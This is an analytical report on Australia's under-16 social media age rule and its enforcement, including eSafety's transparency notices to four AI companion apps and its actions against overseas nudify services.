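A child who can't have an account on a social network such as Instagram can't use a chatbot that requires one. But eSafety treats WhatsApp and Messenger as outside the rule, so a 14-year-old who loses Instagram could still use a chatbot that Meta offers in either of them. When one account covers several services, eSafety wants the company to stop under-16s from logging in to the restricted service but doesn't expect it to delete the whole account. A child who can't log in to YouTube may keep her Google account and any chatbot that Google lets her use through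 it.

eSafety names ten platforms that it considers restricted: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Its examples of services outside the rule include Discord, Pinterest, Roblox and WhatsApp. Several others, including Bluesky and the dating apps of Match, told eSafety that they meet the conditions. None of the services named is a companion app or an assistant. The lists aren't exhaustive, so this doesn't amount to a ruling that companions are exempt, but it does suggest that they haven't been a priority under this rule.

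Companion companies might also seek some of the exemptions. A company whose chatbot offers emotional support might claim that the product's primary purpose is users' health, and one that sells a tutor with a personality might claim education. A private app doesn't need either argument, but an app with a busy public feed might, and eSafety would then compare the company's claim with what people do on the app.

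### What children can do without an account

Under the rule, under-16s can still look at social media without logging in, including most YouTube videos and some public Facebook pages. eSafety says it focuses on accounts because logged-in features, such as notifications and personalised feeds, encourage children to stay longer and can show them more harmful material.

That reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. A chatbot usually remembers less between visits if the user has no account, so a lasting relationship is harder to form. But a single conversation can still include sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, and the company has even less information for working out the user's age. If a social network let visitors use its chatbot without logging in, the minimum age rule wouldn't stop a 12-year-old from using it. The industry codes would still apply, because they depend on what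 the chatbot can produce, not on whether the child has an account.

### The first year

In January 2026 eSafety reported that platforms had removed access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts by mid-December. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17, so either many of them had several accounts or the total includes dormant and duplicate ones. The platforms removed access to many accounts in a short time, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media.

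Meta has since reported its own total of 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts removed in the rule's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta also said it had made reporting easier for parents and done more to stop children from registering again. A child who opens a new account after each removal adds to the total again, so a high number could reflect either good enforcement or children repeatedly rejoining.

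Surveys of children are more informative. Government research released in March found that seven in ten underage children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). That figure probably covers only children who had accounts before the rule, because eSafety's later survey found a much lower rate among children in general.

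That survey compared the weeks around the start of the rule with March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth. Yet 81.5% of the 803 children in the follow-up had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. At least 39% had therefore used one without reporting an account of their own, perhaps by watching YouTube logged out or borrowing a parent's account.

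Most children used social media as often in March as before the rule, and their parents knew less about that use, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). eSafety blamed the platforms for not introducing effective age checks. eSafety has an interest in that explanation, since the alternative is that the law is at fault, but independent research partly supports the explanation.

That research, published in the *British Medical Journal* in June, followed more than 400 teenagers from before the rule took effect until three months afterwards. *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem*, by Angus and Parker, reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Of those who tried to use a restricted service, between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and 6% to 11% a private browser. About a third of the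 under-16s still on the platforms had never faced a sophisticated age check, so their access was not the result of one failing.

Platforms only have to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, so a platform doesn't automatically break the law when a 14-year-old has one. eSafety expects platforms to find existing underage accounts, prevent new ones, deter workarounds and correct mistakes. It also expects them to recheck a user's age if there are signs that the user is under 16, even if the user has already passed a check. Because age checks have limited accuracy, a platform might be excused for some of the underage accounts that remain, but only if it checked ages.

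eSafety's compliance update of 31 March drew on compulsory information notices to the ten named platforms. The regulator had investigations under way by then and promised action against any platform that hadn't taken reasonable steps. No platform had received a fine by July, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*. The maximum is 150,000 penalty units, a unit whose dollar value the government adjusts from time to time. At the present rate that is $54.6 million, up from $49.5 million when the rule began.

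### The High Court challenges

On 3 November 2026 the seven judges of the High Court, Australia's highest court, began a two-day hearing of two challenges to the rule. One came from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, and the other from Reddit. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but the court has long held that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication. A law may limit that freedom if the limit is justified.

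Reddit's lawyer called the rule a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government's lawyer described it as a modest, non-partisan and justified limit. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

Reddit also argues that it isn't a social media site, according to TechSpot's *Reddit tells Australian court it isn't a social media site* (2026). This argument could matter more to companion companies, because a ruling on what counts as social interaction between users would help to classify companion apps with a public feed. A ruling that the age limit is unconstitutional wouldn't by itself remove the codes on chatbot outputs, which don't depend on section 63D.

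### The bill to strengthen enforcement

The government introduced a bill in June 2026 to give eSafety stronger powers over the platforms. At the time, the Commissioner could demand information about their efforts to exclude children, but not documents. A regulator mostly learns what a company chooses to write in reply to such demands. Internal documents could show what the company's staff knew and which age checks they rejected.

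The bill would also let eSafety seek evidence from third parties, such as app stores and age-check providers, and would double the maximum penalty. Reports put the new maximum at $99 million, twice the old figure of $49.5 million. If the bill doubles the number of penalty units, the maximum would be about $109 million at the current value of a unit.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* records. The next day the Liberal Party and the Greens sent it to an eight-week Senate inquiry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the delay would let platforms delete evidence. Greens senator David Shoebridge asked why the government needed to double a penalty that nobody had used. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected to "regulatory fishing expeditions" in its *Coercive new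 powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban*.

*Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reports that the committee backed the bill in August, including the higher penalties. The bill returned to the Senate in September, and the government proposed adding compulsory questioning, with up to 12 months in jail as a possible punishment. The opposition's communications spokeswoman rejected the addition in Sarah Henderson's *Coalition backs parents and transparency as Labor pushes sweeping new eSafety powers*. She also objected that eSafety could compel documents from almost anyone, including children and their parents. Because the Coalition opposed the questioning powers, the government would have needed the Greens' support to pass them.

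Reports conflict on whether the bill then became law, so its passage is unconfirmed. In late September, GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026) described the higher penalties as already in place. In its November report on the High Court hearing, ABC News still gave the maximum as $49.5 million and mentioned only that the government had been considering stronger laws in June. GMJ News may have reported the bill as if it had already passed, and the ABC News figure was out of date even without the bill, since eSafety had been giving the maximum as $54.6 million since July.

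Even if the bill passed, it would have little direct effect on a private companion app, because its new powers concern the minimum age rule. Angus and Parker say they would bring eSafety's investigative powers under this rule into line with those it already has for other online safety duties.

### Does the rule push children towards chatbots?

Children who lose their social media accounts may turn to chatbots for company, since these are available at any hour. eSafety says that under-16s may move to other services, giving messaging and gaming platforms as examples, and promises to monitor this. A platform must also report a significant increase in users under 16 to eSafety as part of its self-assessment. But a private companion app can't become a restricted platform just because more children use it, because its users still wouldn't interact with each other.

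No published data show that the rule has increased children's use of companions. eSafety's survey on AI tools took place after the rule began and has no matching survey from before it. Only 4% of children had recently used a companion, so unless many hid their use, the rule could have led at most 4% to use one at that time. It is very unlikely that all of them started because of the rule. The possible effect on assistant use is larger because far more children use assistants.

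The surveys of social media use give another reason for doubt. If most children used social media as often in March as before, they had no lost hours to fill, and any early displacement would have to come from the minority who lost access.

Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s at about the time the rule began. That may have reduced companion use while the social media rule increased it, so unchanged total use wouldn't prove that the rule had no effect. The rule could also reduce children's chatbot use by blocking their access to chatbots inside social networks and to posts that promote companion apps.

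A convincing study would follow the same children from before the rule until well after it and measure their use of companions and assistants separately. Researchers could then compare the change among 14- and 15-year-olds with the change among 16- and 17-year-olds, who may keep their accounts. If companion use rose from 4% to 7% in the younger group and from 6% to 8% in the older one, the estimated effect of the rule would be one percentage point, the difference between the two increases. This comparison is especially useful in Australia because Character.AI's withdrawal and the industry codes apply to everyone under 18 and so affect both groups.

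Comparing children who lost their accounts with children who kept them would be less reliable. A 15-year-old who still has an account may look older than she is, be more determined to stay online, or have more permissive parents. Any of these could also affect her use of chatbots.

The study would also have to be large. Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points. If one in five of the children who no longer had accounts had taken up a companion as a result, companion use among all children would have risen by about two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,900 children in each of two separate random surveys. Following the same children would reduce that number, but adding an older comparison group would increase it. The *British Medical Journal* study had just over 400 participants and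 eSafety's follow-up had 803, so neither could have reliably detected such a change, even with the right questions.

It is too late to collect a proper baseline, although app companies' usage records might supply part of one. eSafety has appointed an academic advisory group led by Stanford University to assess the rule's effects, and the Minister must start an independent review by December 2027. Until somebody publishes a suitable comparison, it is reasonable to conjecture either that the rule drives children to AI companions or that it makes no difference.

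### Safety for the children who stay

Critics also argue that an age limit gives platforms less reason to protect the children who get past it. In *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*, the independent MP Sophie Scamps told Parliament that a child who lies about their age enters a service designed for adults, where algorithms treat the child as an adult. She argued that the rule "has removed the obligation for platforms to make their content safe".

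That overstates the legal change. The rules on unlawful material still apply to social media, and the Age-Restricted Material Codes still protect under-18s there. But Scamps is right that some protection can disappear. eSafety says some codes have measures for services that permit under-16s to have accounts, and that these measures continue to apply to services outside the minimum age rule. A platform that officially has no users under 16 has no reason to build a version for them, and would find it awkward to publish research on their experiences there.

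Children may also be less willing to ask for help on a service they aren't supposed to use. To limit this problem, eSafety won't tell a restricted platform that a user is under 16 to get the age limit enforced when that user reports cyberbullying or the sharing of an intimate image. The platform may still find out in other ways. The fall in parents' awareness is harder to remedy, and it means that some children have lost their parents' help.

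*Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the government has defended the rule by comparing it to the minimum drinking age. The comparison fairly answers the claim that a widely broken limit must be useless, since a drinking age can delay or reduce drinking without preventing it. It doesn't address Scamps's concern about what happens to children who get past the age limit.

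The digital duty of care is a better answer, because it requires companies to reduce risks on the service itself. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the new law covers AI chatbots as well as social media. Angus and Parker think the duty may be the more important reform, since keeping teenagers off a few platforms doesn't change how those platforms work.

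The same objection applies to companion companies that exclude minors. An adults-only app can drop its teenage settings, stop studying teenage users and treat everyone who remains as an adult. A child who still gets in may then talk to a less cautious character than before.

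## What four companion companies told the regulator

A company may ban children from its app without ever checking whether the ban works, and outsiders can't check because the conversations are private. eSafety can make companies answer questions, and on 16 October 2025 it sent transparency notices to the companies behind four companion apps: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It published a summary of their answers in March 2026.

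### How a transparency notice works

The notices are based on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of what the Minister for Communications expects from social media, messaging services, games, websites and apps. The Minister made the list in January 2022 and extended it in May 2024. Under it, providers should take reasonable steps to keep users safe, to keep children away from class 2 material and to make generative AI features safe. If children are likely to use a service, their best interests should be a primary consideration in its design.

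The Expectations are broader than the industry codes, applying to harmful activity as well as harmful material. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) says they also cover promotion of self-harm, even when the material is too mild for class 1 or class 2. A chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for logging off falls outside the codes' five categories, but eSafety could reasonably ask the chatbot's operator what it does to prevent this.

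In a notice, eSafety can ask a company for descriptions of its safety tools, its reasons for choosing them, and figures on staffing or performance. The company has at least 28 days to fill in a template, and must answer truthfully as far as it is able to. It can ask eSafety not to publish confidential information, but it can't withhold that information from eSafety. Under the Act as first published (Australian Government, 2021), no one can refuse to report because the answers might incriminate them.

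Under the *Online Safety Act 2021*, the maximum penalty for not complying is 500 penalty units, or 2,500 for a company. In October 2025 the company maximum was $825,000, and eSafety warned the four companies that they could face that amount per day, presumably because each further day without a response would be a new contravention. At the current value of a penalty unit, the company maximum is about $910,000.

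Fines can be hard to collect. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), which includes briefing notes for Senate hearings, records fines of $610,500 for X and $957,780 for Telegram, which answered 160 days late. Neither company paid, and the court case against X was still running in April 2026. None of the four companion companies is on the notes' list of companies that eSafety had acted against over their reporting.

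A company can also ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review a notice. The four companies might have had an argument for review, because the Act says a notice must cover 6 to 24 months. eSafety gives the reporting period for these notices as 1 July to 30 September 2025, which is three months, and its published findings don't explain the difference.

### Why weak safeguards are not an offence in themselves

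The Act states that the Expectations don't create a duty that anyone can enforce in court. A company can therefore comply with its notice by admitting that it has no safety staff and no filters, but could face a penalty for ignoring the notice even if its safeguards are excellent. If the answers show poor safety practices, eSafety can publish a statement that the company isn't meeting the Expectations, and hope that the damage to its reputation leads it to improve.

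Reset.Tech Australia's *Accountability & Safety requirements*, a 2024 civil-society paper that predates the companion notices, warned that the Expectations might do little for safety because voluntary standards often go unimplemented. That concern is especially strong for companion companies, most of which are small, based abroad and little known to Australian parents. eSafety seems to accept part of the criticism. Its notes for senators describe the Expectations as a transparency tool and refer to the codes on the question of what eSafety would do about AI companies that fall short.

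eSafety may still use the answers to assess a company's compliance with a code or standard. The Age-Restricted Material Codes didn't yet apply to companions in the period the notices covered, so weak protection against pornography or self-harm material couldn't breach them. But the DIS Standard had been in force since December 2024. If one of the apps was a high impact generative AI service, it already had to prevent child sexual exploitation material in its outputs, and a company's admission that it didn't check those outputs could be evidence of a breach.

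The notices also gave eSafety information early, since it can't demand compliance reports from stand-alone apps under the age-restricted code until March 2027.

### Why these four companies

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes the four as among the most popular companions with Australian children. That is a fair description of Character.AI, which 5% of children had used. Chub AI and Nomi had reached only 0.4% and 0.3% of the children in eSafety's survey, or roughly eight and six of the 1,950 respondents. The survey came after the notices, so eSafety couldn't have used it to choose, and it may have had good reason to question a small but risky app.

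Leaving out AI assistants is the larger omission, since about ten times as many children had used them as had used AI companions. eSafety told its staff to say, if senators asked about ChatGPT and Grok, that it considers many factors and that sending a one-off notice to more than about four companies would delay the results. It had earlier sent X a notice about Grok and pro-terror material. X challenged the notice, and the tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

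### What the companies reported

The table summarises the answers for July to September 2025. "Relevant models" excludes models that eSafety wouldn't expect a company to check, such as those that only convert text to speech.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None robust | None robust | None robust | None robust |
| Action on underage users it found | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
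| Checks on user prompts | All models | Some models | Keyword list for child sexual exploitation on 56% of models; none for self-harm or pornography | 67% of models for child sexual exploitation; 50% for self-harm and pornography |
| Checks on outputs | All relevant models | All relevant models except one that a partner hosted | None | Some models; eSafety's figures conflict |
| Response to self-harm in prompts | Directed users to help | A different model replied; accounts of the help it gave conflict | None | No referral to help |
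| Warning about child sexual exploitation material | Pop-up rebuke in the under-18 version | None | Message about criminality if it detected images | None |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | No dedicated staff | No dedicated staff |

All four companies relied on app store ratings, users' own statements of their age, or both. Apple's ratings kept children out only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Character.AI had a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notification after an hour of use. A 13-year-old who claimed to be an adult would presumably have got the adult version.

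Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit characters for Australian users from July 2025. But Australians who searched for some characters saw a message advising them to use a VPN, which can disguise a user's location and so get around the block.

Chub AI's models all came from the open-source community, and the company had trained just over half of them further. It didn't check any outputs, and relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. That approach can reduce the risk, but without checks Chub AI couldn't know by how much.

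Chai had no output checks on 11% of its models. That figure understates the gap because two-thirds of its models weren't relevant to the question, and a third of the relevant ones had no output checks. Chai said the partner that hosted the unchecked model screened users' prompts instead.

Nomi's results are unclear because eSafety contradicts itself. According to the text of the findings, Nomi lacked self-harm checks on the outputs of 17% of its models, but according to the description of the accompanying chart, it had them on 17% and lacked them on 83%. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way. Nomi's percentages fit a total of six models, so either one or five had no self-harm checks on their outputs.

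The findings also conflict on Chai's response to self-harm. eSafety lists Chai among the companies that didn't direct users to support. Yet it also reports Chai's statement that a specially trained model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation" when its filters detected an intention to self-harm. Perhaps eSafety didn't consider those resources adequate, or Chai described its system differently in two answers.

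None of the companies used sentiment analysis, which tries to detect whether a user's messages are becoming more negative. Chai called it unsuitable for fiction, an objection with some merit, since a user writing a tragedy may be happy. Chai said it instead tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation. Nomi said a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy. That may often be true, but it relies on the model to detect problems in a conversation it is taking part in.

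All the companies except Chub AI used people's past conversations to train their models further. This can make a character more personal, but the model can also learn from harmful exchanges unless the company removes them first. Character.AI and Chai said they screened this data for child sexual exploitation material, self-harm and pornography. Nomi mentioned the first two but not pornography.

eSafety's publicity about illegal material went a little further than its evidence. In its findings, eSafety wrote that neither Chai nor Nomi *stated* that it reported child sexual exploitation material to the authorities or to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it told the media that they did not report it. That may well be true, since both companies had confirmed user complaints about such material, but an omission from a form doesn't prove it. Nomi gave users who repeatedly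 prompted for this material a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inappropriate. Character.AI reported known material in users' prompts to the US centre but not new material.

Nomi had seven employees and said they shared the safety work. Character.AI had 37 safety workers, 11 of them contract moderators, and a company as small as Nomi can't be expected to match that. But someone still has to read a complaint about a suicidal user on a Sunday, and when everyone shares that job, it is easier for each person to assume someone else has done it.

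User complaints are a poor guide to which app was safest. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm. Nomi confirmed none about pornography and two about each of the other subjects. Character.AI had more users and more people handling complaints, and the figures include only reports of breaches of a company's own rules. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography or self-harm, so it couldn't confirm reports about either. All 47 of its reports on child sexual exploitation came from expert organisations and concerned drawings.

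### What each company changed

Character.AI made the largest change. In late October 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and said it would end such chats for them by 25 November, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It also announced a system that infers age partly from the characters a user chooses. eSafety dates both the age checks and the end of under-18 chat in Australia to early 2026, so either the change reached Australia late or the company took longer than planned. Character.AI also told eSafety that it was developing sentiment analysis.

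Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025 by blocking Australian internet addresses. This was two weeks before it received the notice, although eSafety's March announcement listed the withdrawal among the changes since the companies received their notices. eSafety's briefing notes give the correct order. Chub AI left while eSafety was talking to it about the Expectations, and eSafety sent the notice anyway because the process had begun and the app might return. Chub AI's answers therefore describe its last three months in Australia.

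Chai ended free access for Australians, who now need a subscription to chat. That will keep out some children, but payment alone doesn't prove age, since a child may use a parent's card or a gift card. Chai also improved its reporting system and began redirecting some harmful prompts as users sent them.

Nomi promised further age assurance and better detection of child sexual exploitation and self-harm material. It also added a hidden instruction to every character's prompt to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. Adding the instruction takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only makes bad replies less likely. A filter on outputs would still be needed to catch the rest.

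### How far the notices caused the changes

eSafety's contact with Chub AI before the notice probably caused the company's withdrawal, or at least hastened it, though the notice itself can't have caused it. A small company with few Australian users might rather leave than answer a regulator's questions.

Character.AI announced its limits about two weeks after its notice, but it had stronger reasons to act than the notice. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was going ahead, and other families were suing too. The limits also applied to under-18s generally, not only to Australians, and a company would be unlikely to give up its teenage users worldwide because of one country's questionnaire.

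Australian pressure on Character.AI also began before the notice. eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026) includes papers for a meeting with the company on 17 September 2025, which set out the duties in the coming code, including age checks for the riskiest services. Those duties probably explain the Australian age checks better than the notice does, because eSafety can enforce them. They probably also better explain Chai's paywall, which Chai described as in place on 8 March 2026, the day before the code took effect.

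Companies that didn't receive these notices offer a rough comparison. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* reports on a survey of 50 AI platforms, of which nine had introduced or announced age assurance and another 11 had blanket content filters or planned to block Australians. Even if all four companion companies were among those 20, at least 16 others had taken or planned such steps without receiving a notice.

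All four recipients made or promised changes, a higher proportion than in the survey. But eSafety chose them partly for their risks, and it consulted them again before publication, which gave them a reason to improve and a chance to have the improvement mentioned. The other platforms did not get that opportunity. The notices may have had the most effect on smaller fixes, such as Nomi's hidden instruction, because a company of seven people can learn what it has neglected from a detailed question about self-harm safeguards.

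### What the answers leave out

eSafety didn't test any of the companies' claims. The threat of a penalty discourages lying, and several of the answers were embarrassing enough to be credible. A company has little reason to invent the fact that it has no safety staff. Favourable answers deserve more caution, particularly Character.AI's claim to filter every relevant model, because it had the most to gain from looking responsible.

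eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* lists the March summary as its report on these notices. The further report that eSafety promised for May 2026 was its survey of children, not a fuller version of the companies' answers. The summary leaves out some details for public safety and, unless it states otherwise, gives worldwide figures. It doesn't show how many Australian children received a harmful reply, or whether the safeguards that companies introduced after September 2025 worked.

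The percentages are also shares of models rather than of conversations. If Nomi's main model handled nine in ten chats, failing to check its output would matter far more than failing to check a model that makes occasional pictures. eSafety says the main model had no output checks for pornography, but doesn't say how much of the traffic it handled.

eSafety did ask for the error rate of each safety tool. Chub AI had none, and Nomi said it had stopped recording some of its figures more than a year earlier. Chai rated its tools as having high, medium or low error. Character.AI said its methods didn't produce an error rate, but that it measured precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the filter catches. eSafety didn't publish those results or comment on how well any company's tools worked. Without the recall figure, a filter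 that runs on every model but misses four in ten replies encouraging suicide would get the same entry in the table as one that misses almost none.

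## Enforcement against services based abroad

eSafety can embarrass a company by publishing weak answers to a transparency notice, but to penalise it for poor safeguards it needs a breach of a code or standard. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, the public list of such cases, had seven entries by early November 2026, and none of them names an AI companion or an Australian company. Three of the entries concern "nudify" services, which use generative AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They are the best available guide to how eSafety would treat a companion app run from overseas.

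### From complaint to court

Any Australian resident can complain to eSafety about a breach, but eSafety can act without a complaint. Its *Codes and Standards* (2025) explains that the regulator also relies on compliance reports, news stories and its own tests of a service. In an investigation, eSafety can compel anyone to provide documents or answers, and a person who refuses without a valid exemption may face civil or criminal penalties. The Commissioner or her delegate then decides whether the company has broken the rule, and doesn't need a court's agreement at this stage.

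What eSafety can do next depends on whether the company broke a code or a standard:

| Option | Breach of a code | Breach of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | Yes | Yes |
| Direction to comply | Yes | No |
| Enforceable undertaking | Yes | Yes |
| Infringement notice, injunction or court penalty | Only if the company disobeys a direction | Yes |

An enforceable undertaking is an agreement that eSafety can ask a court to enforce. eSafety can also use an infringement notice to demand a set sum from a company without going to court, but it has to sue if the company doesn't pay.

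Only a court can impose the maximum penalty. For a company, the maximum was $49.5 million when the companion rules began and is now $54.6 million. An individual can be penalised up to a fifth of the company maximum.

Under a code, a company therefore owes no penalty for a breach before eSafety directs it to comply. If an erotic companion app ignored the age-check rule from March 2026, received a direction in November with 30 days to comply, and added a check on the last day, it would owe no penalty for the eight months before the direction. Under a standard, eSafety could seek a penalty for the whole period. Requiring a direction first is fair to companies, because the codes use vague words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", and a direction specifies what is wrong. But it also gives a small foreign company little reason to comply until eSafety notices it.

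A company can challenge a direction by asking eSafety to reconsider within 30 days or by applying to the Administrative Review Tribunal within 28 days. eSafety can also ask the Federal Court to order a provider to stop offering its service in Australia, but only if the service has broken a civil penalty provision at least twice in the past 12 months and its continued operation poses a significant risk to community safety. Disobeying a direction counts towards the two occasions but breaking a code doesn't, so eSafety couldn't seek this order against a companion that had only broken a code.

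### The nudify cases

On 2 September 2025 eSafety sent a formal warning to a UK company behind two nudify websites, which together had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety had found that schoolchildren were using them to make fake nudes of their classmates. The sites advertised that they could undress "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option.

The eSafety Commissioner based the warning on the DIS Standard. She found that the company had failed to deter users from generating child sexual exploitation material, prevent it in outputs or detect it automatically. She also found that it had not given users the required information about eSafety. She could have gone straight to court but didn't need to. By November the company had blocked Australians from its services, and the Commissioner now counted three of them.

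The three services later came back under a new owner, with compulsory age checks and other safety measures that eSafety hasn't described. Age checks alone don't satisfy the Standard, and eSafety hasn't said whether the new owner has also stopped the model from producing illegal images.

eSafety (2026) took its first action under the Age-Restricted Material Codes on 19 May 2026, against a provider based in Argentina. The provider's nudify service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits in March, after a sharp rise over six months. eSafety had contacted the company soon after the codes took effect and received no reply, so it issued a direction to comply within 14 days. That deadline fell before the deadlines for seeking a review.

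eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* puts the service in Tier 1 and lists two breaches. The company had no appropriate age check before users could generate pornography, and none before they could view it.

The company then withdrew the service and two associated ones from Australia, as Michael West Media's *Deepfake AIs shut down as beefed-up social ban looms* (2026) reported on 26 June. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* explained that Australians could still see blurred landing pages but couldn't log in. The services were to stay closed to Australians until age checks were in place. eSafety now put the first service's traffic at 50,000 visits a month, without explaining why this differed from its May figure.

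On 16 June, eSafety sent a second direction, *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), to another nudify company. It listed the same two breaches and set a deadline of 16 July, and the company promised to comply. By eSafety's count, the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had by then either withdrawn or taken steps to obey the law. That number matches the combined total of the three services in the UK case, the three that withdrew in June and the one that received the second direction.

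Both directions concerned a breach that is easy to prove. An official can open the website and see whether it asks for proof of age, and a nudify service clearly makes sexual images. The same approach would work against an erotic companion with no age check. It would be much less useful against a friendship app that relies on filters, because eSafety would need more than one bad reply to show that the filters were inadequate.

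### Has a companion app faced formal action?

The latest entry on eSafety's list, dated 6 November 2026, is the only one that might involve an AI companion. It comes under the code for relevant electronic services, which covers messaging, dating and multiplayer games. The provider had failed to carry out risk assessments or to give eSafety its risk profile and reasons when asked. eSafety withheld the provider's name on public safety grounds and didn't describe the service.

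eSafety's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) puts most messaging services, dating services and games with chat into pre-assessed categories, so their providers generally don't have to assess the whole service. They do have to assess any AI companion chatbot they add as a feature. Given the breaches, the service in the November case may have had such a chatbot, or it may have been an unusual communication service that fitted none of the pre-assessed categories, but the public record doesn't show which.

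No publicly identified companion app had faced formal action under a code or standard by early December 2026. This excludes the four transparency notices because they did not allege a breach.

Good compliance alone does not easily explain the lack of action. Reuters' *Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026), the original report of the 50-platform survey, also gives separate results for companion chatbots. The reporters sent prompts asking for restricted content, read the companies' policies and asked the companies about their plans. A week before the companion rules began, three-quarters of the companions had no working or planned filters or age checks, and one in six had not published an email address for reporting breaches.

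Some of those companies may have complied by the deadline or soon afterwards. Candy AI, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters that they planned to, but gave no details. eSafety may also have fixed problems privately, since its guidance allows for informal requests. The code's grace period lasted until 9 September. The regulator had also made generative AI and nudify services a priority, and it makes sense to start with services that have victims in schools and no obvious legitimate use. But if even half of the companions without safeguards in March still lacked them, eSafety would have many straightforward age-check cases.

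### What a withdrawal achieves

The UK company withdrew within three months of its warning, and the company in the May case withdrew within six weeks of its direction, even though it had ignored eSafety's earlier approach. A court case could have taken years, as eSafety's ongoing case against X over a transparency notice shows.

However, a company that blocks Australian internet addresses can keep the same model and offer the same outputs everywhere else. Australians can often still reach the service with a VPN, as Chub AI advised its users to do. In the cases with a known outcome, the companies either left Australia or added age checks. None has publicly had to show that its model now produces fewer illegal or restricted outputs.

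Users may also move to services that eSafety hasn't noticed. The nudify service in the May case gained much of its Australian traffic over six months that overlapped with the UK company's withdrawal. Some of its new users probably came from the blocked sites, although its traffic could have risen anyway. Even if all of its nearly 40,000 monthly visits came from people who had lost the UK services, that would be only two-fifths of the original 100,000. The other users could have stopped, used a VPN or gone to one of many smaller sites.

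eSafety's announcements about these cases don't compare reports of fake nudes before and after a withdrawal. That comparison would be better evidence than visits to blocked sites, which don't measure the harm. The Commissioner said in November 2025 that the UK company's withdrawal would have a tangible impact on the number of children who become victims. That may well be right, because a teenager who acts on impulse is less likely to make a fake nude if the first few sites don't work.

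Withdrawal is a less attractive remedy for companion apps than for nudify services. The Commissioner sees no positive use for nudify services, so Australia loses nothing of value when one leaves. An adult who talks to a companion every evening loses a lawful service and what she considers a relationship, so she has a stronger reason to get around the block than someone who wants one picture. A child who depends on the app may also lose it overnight, with nobody to notice how she reacts.

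The code may also drive out companies that take it seriously. HammerAI, a chatbot provider, told Reuters that it would initially block Australia to comply with the code. If such companies withdraw and careless ones stay, Australian teenagers who look for a companion will find a worse selection than before. eSafety can prevent this only by pursuing the companies that don't answer its letters.

### Collecting a penalty from a foreign company

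A court can order a foreign company to pay, but eSafety may be unable to collect the money. Courts in many countries generally refuse to enforce another state's penalties, and a small companion company may have no office, staff or bank account in Australia. For such a company, whether the maximum penalty is $1 million or $49.5 million makes little practical difference. The penalties of up to 5% of revenue in the new digital duty of care don't solve this collection problem.

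eSafety has to identify the right company and deliver documents to it before it can collect a penalty. Digital Policy Alert's *Telegram withdrew its case against eSafety Commissioner* describes a case that the messaging company brought in the Federal Court in April 2025 over a transparency notice. Telegram argued that it wasn't the "provider" of its own app and that eSafety hadn't given the notice properly. It dropped the case in November. The issue may remain, because eSafety lists the provider in a later case, dated 29 July 2026, as "Telegram FZ-LLC or Telegram Messenger, Inc." That case is before a court and concerns pro-terror material under a standard.

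eSafety can get more from larger companies, which have more to lose in Australia. In August 2026 it secured an enforceable undertaking from Roblox, the US gaming platform. The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) reports that eSafety's tests found adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Roblox agreed to fix this, make the accounts of under-16s private by default and improve its reporting tools.

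An undertaking of this kind would suit a large companion company. It could specify how often the company must test its models and how many safety staff it must employ, which the codes leave open. But the company would have to agree to it, and a provider with no Australian assets has little reason to sign.

### App stores, search engines and payments

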